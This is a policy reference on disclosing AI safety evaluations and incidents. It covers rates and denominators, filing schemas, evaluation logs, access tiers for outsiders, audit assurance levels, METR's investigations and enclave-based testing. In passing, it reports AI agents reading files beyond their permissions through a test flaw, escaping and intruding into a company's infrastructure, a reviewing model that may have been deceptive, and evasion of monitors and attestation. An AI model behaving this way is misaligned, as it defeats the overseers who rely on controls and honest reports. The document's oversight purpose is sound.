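Developer C found ten times as many incidents as Developer D, but D's rate is 20 times as high. An evaluator who saw only the incident counts would wrongly conclude that C had the worse record. Dividing by the total number of runs would still understate D's rate, at eight per 100,000. An evaluator therefore needs the number of runs in which someone could have noticed a problem.

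The two companies might also be doing different work. One that tests its agents on difficult hacking tasks should expect more escapes than one that mostly has them write reports, just as a hospital with sicker patients should expect more deaths. It would help to have separate counts for tests and ordinary work, and for agents with and without internet access.

Anthropic's September card has the opposite problem, because it gives rates without the totals next to them. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single model responses). That could mean fewer than 100 cases if Anthropic monitored a million completions, or nearly a million if it monitored ten billion. The monitored completions also include both ordinary work and test transcripts.

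A completion is also a small unit, since an agent may produce hundreds or thousands of them in one long task. If 0.01 percent of completions involved an incident and a task took 1,000 completions, about 10 percent of such tasks could include one. The real figure may be far lower, since Anthropic gave only an upper limit and several incidents may occur in the same task. Still, readers would get a very different impression of the same data from "up to one task in ten" than from "less than 0.01 percent."

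Testing before release can miss rare behavior that later appears in use, because customers run a model far more often than testers do. A model that does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 tests without doing it. If customers then run it a million times, they should expect about 100 cases. A developer that reports no incidents in testing should have to say how many tests it ran, and then update its report with results from actual use.

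Companies also have to decide what to count. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that there may be pressure to leave out a near miss because it did no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness. If disclosures left out near misses, a company that stopped an escaping agent at the last moment would look the same as one whose agents never tried to escape.

For its September card, Anthropic had an AI model, Mythos 5, compare a draft of one section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 rated the draft accurate but flagged that staff had grouped one reported incident with two others that the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed other organizations' permission to describe those two and considered them less concerning, which may well be true. In a standard log, the company could have listed all three with dates and severity ratings while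 withholding the descriptions, so readers would at least have known how many there were.

The reported incident occurred in one of thousands of trials at one of Anthropic's outside testing partners. Fable 5.1 used a flaw in the partner's test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing in the same test without anyone noticing, so Fable 5's incident count rose as a result of the new search.

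## In what form should the facts be filed?

Two developers could file the same facts in ways that nobody could compare. One might give its spending limit per attempt and the other for the whole test, or both might leave a field blank for different reasons. Hospital price files were hard to compare for three years, until regulators introduced a common template. A schema is the written specification that prevents this. It lists the fields in a filing, the values each field may take and the file format. It has to settle at least seven things:

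| Decision | What can go wrong without it | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for companies, model versions and tests | One model appears under two names, or two models under one | Use permanent codes from a public list |
| Units | Companies report the same quantity on different scales | Fix one unit for each field |
| Permitted values | A company describes its safeguards as "mostly on" | Offer a short list of defined options |
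| Missing entries | A blank could mean that the company skipped the test or hid the result | Use separate codes for "not tested", "not applicable" and "withheld" |
| Dates | Readers can't tell whether the company set its threshold before seeing the result | Date the threshold, test, release and filing separately |
| Corrections | An embarrassing number disappears | Link each new version to the old one and keep both |
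| Location | Researchers have to search every company's website | Put all public filings in one repository |

Getting identifiers wrong can change the result of an analysis. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database of AI test results, most of them taken from papers. The paper's list of the most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. Combining the two would move the model from seventh place to second. Even consistent spelling wouldn't fully identify the model, because Anthropic released two versions under that name in 2024.

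The name of a test isn't enough either. Published scores for LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, on the same knowledge test include both 63.7 and 48.8, because evaluators used different software to run it. Units cause similar confusion. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower scores are better. The same predictions from Llama 2 7B have a perplexity of 5.47 per token (a word or part of a word) and 8.79 per word.

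### Mortgage files and their automatic checks

A lender files its HMDA data as a plain text file. The first row identifies the lender, and every other row describes one loan or application. The CFPB's *2026 FIG (Filing Instructions Guide)* lists the permitted values for each field. For example, the outcome of an application must be a number from 1 to 8, and 3 means the lender denied it.

Each lender has a 20-character Legal Entity Identifier, an international code that AI companies could also use. A loan's identifier normally starts with this code and ends with two check digits. To check the identifier, a computer replaces each letter with a number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11 and so on) and divides the resulting number by 97. The remainder must be 1. Typing one wrong digit always changes the remainder, so the computer can catch the error without any other information about the loan.

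The filing system also runs four kinds of check on the data, which CFPB's *2021 Edit Specifications* defines:

| Check | Example of a problem | What the lender must do |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactical | The file contains fewer records than the lender declared | Correct it |
| Validity | The decision date is earlier than the application date | Correct it |
| Quality | The lender's tax number differs from last year's | Correct it or confirm that it is accurate |
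| Macro quality | More than 10 percent of the loans are for apartment buildings | Correct it or confirm that it is accurate |

Lenders can't submit the file until they have dealt with every flagged problem, and an authorized representative must then certify that the data are accurate and complete. But if a lender files an income of $80,000 for someone who earns $60,000, the file will probably pass, because both incomes are plausible.

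The schema distinguishes several kinds of missing entry. In the race field, for example, "information not provided" has a different code from "not applicable". Lenders exempt from certain fields enter "Exempt" in text fields and 1111 in some numeric ones. The numeric code was a poor choice, because 1111 can also be a real amount. By 2021 the CFPB had added two checks for misuse of the code. Hospital data had a similar problem when missing ages defaulted to 115.

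Lenders can correct a file by resubmitting it. Only the last version counts, though the CFPB urges lenders to keep the earlier ones, according to regreport.info's *Noting filing season for HMDA data is open, Bureau notes ‘timely’ deadline* (2026). The FFIEC, a council of banking regulators, publishes a frozen copy of the national data. The copy for 2025 shows the data as of June 1, 2026, and covers 4,782 institutions (FFIEC, 2026).

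A frozen copy lets someone repeat a researcher's analysis on the same data. Regulators also publish later versions, which can show that a lender's totals have changed. But the public files leave out loan identifiers, so outsiders would struggle to tell which loans the lender had corrected.

### Tags in company accounts

In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring public companies to attach machine-readable tags to the numbers in their accounts, using a format called XBRL. A tag can identify a number as revenue, in US dollars, for a particular year.

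*Does It Add Up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) examined about 400 of the first filings and found that a quarter had errors, such as totals that did not match the sum of their parts. Automatic checks like those for mortgage files could have caught many of these errors before publication. *XBRL Mandate* (Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng, 2013) found that errors became less common as companies gained experience.

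Companies can create their own tags if no standard one fits. This lets them describe an unusual item accurately, but a computer can't match a custom tag with anything in another company's accounts. AI developers would create the same problem if they could define their own test categories.

At first, fewer than a tenth of the investors surveyed for Harris and Morsfield's *An Evaluation of the Current State and Future of XBRL and Interactive Data for Investors and Analysts* (2012) used the tagged data. Still, Liu, Wang and Yao's *XBRL's Impact on Analyst Forecast Behavior* (2014) found that after the tagging rule, more analysts followed the affected companies and their forecasts were more accurate. Analysts may have benefited indirectly, through commercial databases. But the rule took effect as the financial crisis was easing, when earnings may have become easier to predict anyway.

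### A uniform database with vague categories

Since September 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required large online platforms to send a record to a public database each time they remove or restrict a user's content. All platforms use the same schema. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analyzed 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X, formerly Twitter.

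The schema itself was part of the problem. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, concluded that it gave platforms a lot of discretion over what to disclose. A threat against a politician, for example, could reasonably go under violence, harmful speech or negative effects on elections. Platforms could also choose "scope of platform service", which reveals little about what was wrong with a post. If one platform reports twice as many violent posts as another, a researcher can't tell whether the first had more violence or labeled it differently.

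The same thing could happen with AI incidents if developers had to rate them as "minor", "moderate" or "severe" without clear definitions. Before requiring such a scale, an agency could ask several developers to rate the same 50 incident descriptions. If their ratings often differed, the definitions would need work.

### What AI evaluation software already records

Developers would not have to collect everything from scratch. Inspect, free software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), automatically writes a log whenever someone uses it to run a test. Every Eval Ever, the schema behind Batzner and colleagues' database, is a common format for results from many sources, including Inspect. The table draws on their paper and on UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the software's technical reference:

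| | Inspect log | Every Eval Ever record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, settings and any switch to a fallback model | Name, developer and how the evaluator accessed it |
| Test | Version of the test, its code and supporting software | Name, source of the questions and evaluation software |
| Attempts | Number planned and completed; errors; results someone later invalidated | Overall scores, with individual attempts optional |
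| Who ran the test | No dedicated field | The developer, a third party or the contributor |
| Corrections | The old score stays in the log, with the editor's name and reason | A new record replaces the old one, which stays available |
| Danger threshold | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Developer's safeguards on or off | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

Inspect's record of fallback models would have been useful in the prompt injection tests of Fable 5.1, where an older model handled most of the requests. Inspect also records each attempt's limits on time, text and cost, and any changes to the settings during the test.

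A full log can take up several gigabytes and contain everything the model wrote, including dangerous material. But according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, software can separately read the header, which contains the settings and overall scores. A developer could therefore file only the header, without publishing the model's answers.

However, the log is an ordinary file on the developer's computer, so if a test goes badly, the developer can delete the log and run the test again. Each run has a unique code, but the codes aren't consecutive, so a deleted run leaves no gap in the numbering.

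Every Eval Ever has a different weakness because its contributors can submit only what someone recorded. The database lets them leave many fields empty, since requiring those fields would exclude most published results. For 98 percent of results, the service that ran the model is missing or unknown. If each of the 31 reporting formats in the database counts equally, only 23 percent of entries include "temperature", a setting that affects how random a model's answers are. A law could require companies to record these facts during the test, when doing so takes almost no effort.

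Individual results can reveal errors that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues repeated a set of published tests and compared the scores question by question. On one reasoning test, the published answers from a model called Pythia were blank and had been scored as zeros. When they ran the model themselves, it gave answers, some of them correct. Someone who saw only the published average might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

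### Version histories for safety frameworks

Safety frameworks also need a record of changes. To judge whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an evaluator needs the wording in force on the release date and any later clarification.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, shows its August and November versions side by side. The November version adds sections on internal-use reports and a changelog. The document also marks which passages come from the EU code, SB 53 or elsewhere.

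Some of the smaller edits could matter more than the new sections. In August, the imaginary company promised to review "risks to" public health, safety and society, and gave examples such as economic security and concentration of power. In November, it changed this to "risks of significant harm to" them and removed the examples. A real company could use the new wording to justify ignoring a risk it previously had to review.

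Software can find every changed word, but it can't identify which changes weaken a commitment. METR also renumbered and rearranged the sections, so an automatic comparison would mix the important edits with trivial ones. Giving each requirement a permanent number would help. A company's changelog could then list the old wording, new wording, effective date and reason for each change to a requirement, and its filings could cite the exact version the company had followed.

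SB 53 makes companies publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks, but these disclosures are less useful if the old text disappears from their websites. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal bill, would require a public archive and a detailed changelog for documents that describe how a model should behave. It would require neither for safety frameworks, where an archive would be at least as useful.

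### A sample record

Developer A, the hypothetical company from the start of this reference, might file its test result as follows. The dates are also hypothetical. A header, like the first row of a mortgage file, would identify the company and the schema version.

| Field | Entry | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Record number and version | 17, version 1 | Numbers from the repository |
| Model tested | A-5, build of 2026-03-02 | Code from the public list |
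| Model released | A-5, build of 2026-04-13 | Code from the public list, or NOT RELEASED |
| Test | Network intrusion, version 2 | Code from the public list |
| Test date | 2026-03-04 | Date |
| Danger threshold | 10%, set on 2026-01-12 | 0 to 100% of attempts, with a date |
| Safeguards | ON | ON, OFF or PARTLY ON |
| Spending limit per attempt | 10 | US dollars |
| Attempts started | 20 | Whole number |
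| Attempts excluded | 0 | Whole number |
| Attempts scored | 20 | Whole number |
| Successes | 0 | Whole number |
| Human score on the same test | NOT TESTED | 0 to 100%, NOT TESTED, NOT APPLICABLE or WITHHELD |
| Conclusion | BELOW THRESHOLD | BELOW THRESHOLD, AT OR ABOVE THRESHOLD or INCONCLUSIVE |

The number of attempts started must equal the number excluded plus the number scored, and there can't be more successes than scored attempts. A's record passes, since 20 = 0 + 20. If A had entered 60 attempts started but accounted for only 20, the system would reject the file. It would not detect the false entry if A had made 60 attempts and entered 20.

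**Are there enough attempts to support the conclusion?** The system can calculate the chance that a model exactly at the threshold would do as badly as A's model or worse:

chance = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *t*^*k* × (1 − *t*)^(*n* − *k*), adding up the terms from *k* = 0 to *k* = *s*

Here *n* is the number of scored attempts, *s* is the number of successes, *t* is the threshold and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. For A's record, the formula gives the same 12 percent as before. If the schema flagged any "below threshold" conclusion with a chance above 5 percent, A would have to change its conclusion, explain it or run more attempts. Developer B's record would pass easily.

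Suppose A runs nine more attempts and they all fail. The chance falls to about 4.7 percent, and A files version 2 of the record. The repository should keep version 1. Otherwise, a company could keep adding attempts until it got a result it liked, and readers would see only the last version.

### How to keep the schema from going out of date

AI may change too quickly for a fixed schema. A schema written in 2023 might have had no field for whether a model suspected that it was being tested. Mortgage reporting is a discouraging precedent for adding fields later, since Congress ordered new ones in 2010 and lenders did not have to collect most of them until 2018.

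The basic description of a test changes more slowly than AI does, though. Inspect had reached version 0.3.285 by October 2026, according to UK AISI (2026), while its log format was only on version 2. Its developers can add a field and leave it empty in older logs. A law could fix a small core of fields, such as the model, test, date, attempts and result, and put everything else in modules that an agency could replace. The STREAM criteria could be the basis for a module on chemical and biological tests, with separate modules for cybersecurity and internal deployment.

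Even the core will need occasional changes. The Every Eval Ever schema currently assumes that each result comes from a single model. In EvalEval's *Review summary*, which collects comments on the schema, a reviewer asked how it would handle systems that pass requests between models, as Fable 5.1 does. The reply was that support for such systems would have to wait for a more modular version.

Regular revisions would give companies time to prepare. The CFPB issues a new mortgage filing guide every year. The 2027 edition kept the same fields and permitted values but added, removed or adjusted more than a dozen checks, according to RATA Associates' *2027 HMDA Filing Instructions Guide* (2026). An AI agency could also update its guide yearly and issue urgent changes in between. When it redefined an important field, it could require companies to report both the old and new versions for one period.

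Companies also need somewhere to explain what the codes don't cover. The mortgage schema offers "other" options with short text boxes, but researchers can't easily count or compare free text, and a company could use it to hide bad news. The text should therefore accompany a coded answer, not replace it. If several companies describe the same new problem in the text box, the agency can give it a code in the next revision.

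## Who should be allowed to see which facts?

A schema can also specify who may read each field. For example, mortgage lenders file credit scores with the CFPB, which withholds them from the public to protect applicants' privacy. AI filings would need more levels of access than public and regulator-only. A test transcript might contain instructions for making a weapon, so a company can't publish it, but an evaluator may have to read it to check whether the test worked.

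Four access tiers would cover most cases. The public could read a filing without asking anyone. Approved researchers would apply to an agency, work with detailed records under security rules and publish what they found. Third-party auditors would examine confidential evidence, often inside the company, and publish their conclusions. Regulators would receive the whole filing and could demand more. The table divides the fields listed earlier between these tiers, and adds three kinds of supporting material:

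| Field | Widest tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold and its date; test and model versions; safeguards on or off; tools, time and spending allowed | Public | Readers can't interpret a result without the test conditions, which don't help anyone cause harm |
| Tasks, attempts, excluded runs and successes; human scores; signs that the model knew it was in a test | Public | Outsiders need them to calculate whether the result could be luck |
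| Test attackers' skill, time and access; success rates; which model answered; harmless requests blocked | Public | Customers rely on the safeguard |
| Version and exact settings of a safeguard | Auditors | Attackers could use them to look for gaps |
| Internal tasks; time models work alone; share of activity monitored; share of changes reviewed | Public, in ranges | Exact figures could reveal research strategy, so only auditors and regulators would get them |
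| A monitor's misses and false alarms | Public, as overall rates | A list of what the monitor missed would help someone evade it, so that would go to auditors |
| Framework version; requirements triggered; when and how the company met them; exceptions | Public | Nobody can check a public promise without them |
| Who approved a decision | Auditors | They may need to interview the person; a job title is enough for the public |
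| Incident definition; counts by severity; number of runs; share monitored; who found each incident and when | Public | Counts need a denominator, which the company could round |
| *Individual attempts and transcripts* | Approved researchers | They can reveal errors that averages hide, but dangerous subjects should be for auditors only |
| *Dangerous test questions* | Auditors | They could help someone build a weapon |
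| *An unfixed security flaw behind an incident* | Regulators | Publication should wait until someone has fixed it |

Auditors and regulators would also see everything the public and researchers see. Regulators would get an unreleased model's filing immediately, and the public would get it on release or after a fixed delay. Almost all the original fields can be public because they are counts, dates and settings. It is harder to decide who should see the material behind them.

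### The arguments for publishing and for withholding

Supporters of publication don't want companies to control which facts the public sees. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, made this argument in a July 2026 court brief. According to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), transparency laws can break up large technology companies' "information monopolies" and help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. A lawyer quoted in the institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* said the companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know".

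An agency that approves researchers can also keep out people who would make good use of the data. In 1988, an official deciding who was qualified to study mortgage lending might well have excluded the Atlanta newspaper whose series helped change the law. Public data attract people with different skills and motives, and one of them may notice what the others missed.

Publication makes it easier to compare companies. Auditors who depend on each company's cooperation may avoid comparisons even if they have the data. METR assessed internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety.

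Companies want to protect their trade secrets. When xAI challenged a California law on training data, it argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A competitor that learned which data had worked could copy the result without paying for the failed experiments.

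The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, worries that both the details of biological tests and the attention they attract could lead to misuse. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that reporting on these tests could increase the risks they are meant to measure by making more people aware of how to misuse AI. It proposes publishing some information, sharing some only within networks of trusted experts and keeping the rest private.

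Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test, because developers may train later models on the answers, deliberately or not.

These arguments apply to different facts. A list of datasets may be worth a lot to a competitor, but the number of times a company ran a safety test is worth very little. The misuse argument is strongest for test questions and for the exact weaknesses of a safeguard. It has some force even for scores, since an attacker could use a high score on a dangerous task to choose which model to try. But developers already publish many such scores in their system cards, and withholding them would leave customers and other people exposed to the risk knowing less than attackers who experiment for themselves.

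### Documents, records, models and people

"Access" can mean several things, and each is useful for different questions:

| Access to | What an outsider can do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Find out what the company claims and why | The company wrote them |
| Records, such as test logs and transcripts | Reconstruct what happened | The company may choose which ones to share |
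| The model through an interface | Repeat a test or try a new one | The model may refuse, or behave differently because it suspects a test |
| The model's internals | Look for hidden knowledge or test awareness, or train the model further to draw out more ability | Someone could steal the model |
| Staff | Ask about gaps and contradictions | Employees may be cautious about criticizing their employer |

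In 2024, most outside testers had only black-box access to a model, meaning they could send it questions and read its answers. That year, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors needed more. With "white-box" access to a model's internals, auditors could attack it more effectively, study how it reached its answers and retrain it to reveal hidden abilities. The paper also called for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

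Later experience mostly supports them. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks (single methods that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects). The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

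The attack on Hugging Face shows that access to records can matter more than access to the model. METR's investigators could not query the main model involved, but they learned a great deal by reading what its agents had written. Querying one copy of the model would probably not have revealed how hundreds of copies behaved once they could communicate with each other.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

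An auditor's conclusion is only as good as the evidence behind it, which readers of a short audit statement can't see. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every audit state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are very rough:

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | Conclusion it could support | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | "In three weeks of testing, we found no sign that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks" | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
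| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Also samples of training and test logs, some internals, decision records, past incidents and staff from several departments | "We repeated the company's tests, and this release went through the required checks" | Problems outside the samples; secret training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full internals of all models, training data and safety-related messages, with authority to examine anything | "There were no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
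| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | New evasion techniques; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

In the earlier example, Developer A might have reported only the best 20 of 60 attempts. An AAL-1 auditor would largely accept A's account of the test. An AAL-2 auditor would sample the logs and repeat some of the tests, and could discover the other 40 attempts. An AAL-3 auditor would have seen those attempts as they happened.

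Random sampling can still miss misleading results. If a company reports 200 test results, ten of which are misleading, and an auditor checks ten at random, the chance of picking at least one misleading result is about 41 percent. The auditor could improve the odds by choosing the results that matter most for the release decision, or those with the most excluded runs.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They were unsure about AAL-3 and AAL-4 but thought both might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. They suggest that AAL-4 could eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

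The levels combine the length of an audit, its depth and how much of the company it covers. Real audits don't always match a single level, because a company may give outsiders deep access to one thing for a very short time.

### What METR saw, and who controlled publication

METR has had some of the deepest access that outsiders have described in public. Its three main engagements of 2026 had quite different terms:

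| | Review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Frontier Risk Report | Investigation of OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | February and March | February and March | July and August |
| What METR saw | The unredacted report, a draft internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions | Four companies' most capable internal models, their written reasoning and information about how staff used and monitored them | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and nine OpenAI researchers |
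| What the public did not get | Five passages of Anthropic's report and much of the correspondence | Details that companies removed or made anonymous | Details of how OpenAI trained the main model, and most of the verbatim excerpts METR had selected |
| Company's power over METR's text | Redaction and veto | Redaction of its own information, but no veto | Redaction of any non-public information |

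Anthropic argued in its sabotage risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, a model already on sale, was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion but found several of the supporting arguments weak. Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

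METR also assessed the five redactions. Anthropic had made four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR checked whether the stated reasons were accurate, whether the redactions struck a fair balance and whether they affected any of its disagreements with Anthropic. It thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though part of one could have been public. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to compare the full and redacted versions, and a regulator could fill that gap by asking every auditor to make the same checks.

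The omissions were more interesting than the redactions, because a blacked-out passage at least shows readers that something is missing. Anthropic told METR privately that an automated search for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks. Staff had then checked the missed tasks, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also said that one sabotage test had flaws and that Opus 4.6 probably did worse on it than the company had reported. Standard fields for excluded runs and corrections would have made both facts visible.

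Anyone who compared the public documents could see some problems. Anthropic wrote in its report that none of 16 employees surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to the model's system card, three of them had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers when Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

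Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but people would probably have noticed, because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way. In practice, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Companies could not veto the Frontier Risk Report, but they could silently withdraw before approving the release of their information, so readers can't know whether another company took part and then left.

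For the OpenAI investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at the company's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how much their understanding depended on the data they were given. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and shared 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some from the first set.

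To test whether the data were complete, the team then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity in the period. Any outsider who receives two related sets of records can use this method, though it works less well if a company has left the same events out of both.

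Three people could not read all the text, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis. Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that the model had been deceptive. A regulator that receives millions of pages of transcripts will face the same difficulty, which is another reason to require a short table of results as well as the raw records.

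*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or a later incident in which agents broke into the company's own infrastructure, because its scope was limited to dates that OpenAI set and seven agreed questions. Critics in the online discussion of the report said this scope was too narrow and that the report should not be called independent because OpenAI could redact it. One wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that US investigators get after a plane crash.

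METR's account of the redactions is more favorable to OpenAI. It said that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR also acknowledged that it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions. It similarly acknowledged leaving out of the Frontier Risk Report some unflattering claims that were hard to defend fully and not central to its assessment.

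Companies may reasonably ask whether outsiders will keep their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes deep access less risky for the company, but the public can't tell who is testing what until someone publishes.

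The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, since the attack, METR has urged companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A law could go further by setting the terms of these investigations in advance. It could give investigators access to all records from the relevant period, let the company redact only for listed reasons, and require the company to disclose if it ended an investigation early.

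### How the EU approves researchers

The EU already has a legal version of the approved researcher tier, though for online platforms rather than AI developers. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 29, 2025, researchers have been able to use it to request data that the platforms don't publish:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator. The applicant must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who is funding the work and show that they can keep the data secure.
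2. The application has to explain why the data are necessary for studying a "systemic risk", such as a threat to elections or public health, or how well a platform is reducing it.
3. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve the researcher and sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.
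5. The researcher must make the results available to the public for free.

The platform can raise trade secrets as an objection but doesn't make the final decision. In METR's arrangements, by contrast, the company decided whether the work would happen at all. Researchers also need to know what to ask for, so the detailed rules require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. An AI developer could similarly publish a list of its tests and logs.

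Early enforcement of Article 40 concerned a simpler requirement, that platforms let researchers use data that are already public. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made data requests burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. If platforms resist sharing posts that anyone can read, AI developers would probably resist sharing transcripts that nobody outside the company has seen. A regulator would need staff who could judge whether a developer's technical objections were genuine.

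An approved researcher would also be a poor substitute for an auditor in an emergency. The application process suits a study of a thousand old incidents, but someone investigating an ongoing attack needs access within days.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Sometimes neither side wants to show the other what it has. A government may have a set of questions about biological weapons that it won't give to a company, while the company won't give the government a copy of its model. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer's processor, could let them run the test anyway:

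1. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may reveal, such as the number of correct answers.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the processor issues a signed code that identifies exactly which program is running. This step is called attestation.
3. Each side checks the code. The company then sends its model and the government its questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
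4. The program runs the test, releases the agreed result and deletes everything else.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this approach with UK AISI and Anthropic. The trial showed that the steps could work together, but it used a small public model instead of a secret one. It did not show that the steps would work for a frontier model, which needs many connected processors.

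The company could also load the wrong model. To prevent this, it could file a cryptographic fingerprint of the model it sells. This short code changes if anyone alters the model but can't be used to reconstruct it. The enclave could calculate the fingerprint of the model it received and compare it with the one on file. Someone would still have to confirm that customers were getting the model with that fingerprint.

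Enclaves are less secure when the attacker owns the computer. In 2025, researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from supposedly protected Intel and AMD processors. An attacker could use these keys to fake an attestation. A developer testing its own model on its own hardware would be in a good position to do this. That is one reason Brundage and colleagues' highest level includes physical inspections and taking samples of hardware apart.

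A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method that lets an outsider verify that a particular model produced a particular answer, without seeing the model or trusting the hardware. These proofs take a lot of computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes. If Developer B's 200 attempts each involved 100 responses from a model of that size, proving all 20,000 responses at 15 minutes each would take about 208 days on the same equipment. Several machines could share the work, but frontier models are much larger, so each proof would take more computing.

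These methods are best for repeating a fixed test whose result is a number. They are much less useful for finding something nobody expected. If OpenAI and METR had agreed to release only the agents' success rate, the message board would have stayed secret. To find such things, outsiders still have to sit in the company's offices and read.

### When a disclosure law counts as compelled speech

In the United States, a company can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts are most lenient toward laws that make businesses state simple facts about what they sell. In the leading case, *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no fee" terms to mention that clients who lost might still owe court costs.

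Under *Zauderer*, the government can generally require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. If a court decides the required statement goes beyond this, the government must meet a much harder test, which it often fails.

A California law required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies reveal their opinions on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce it.

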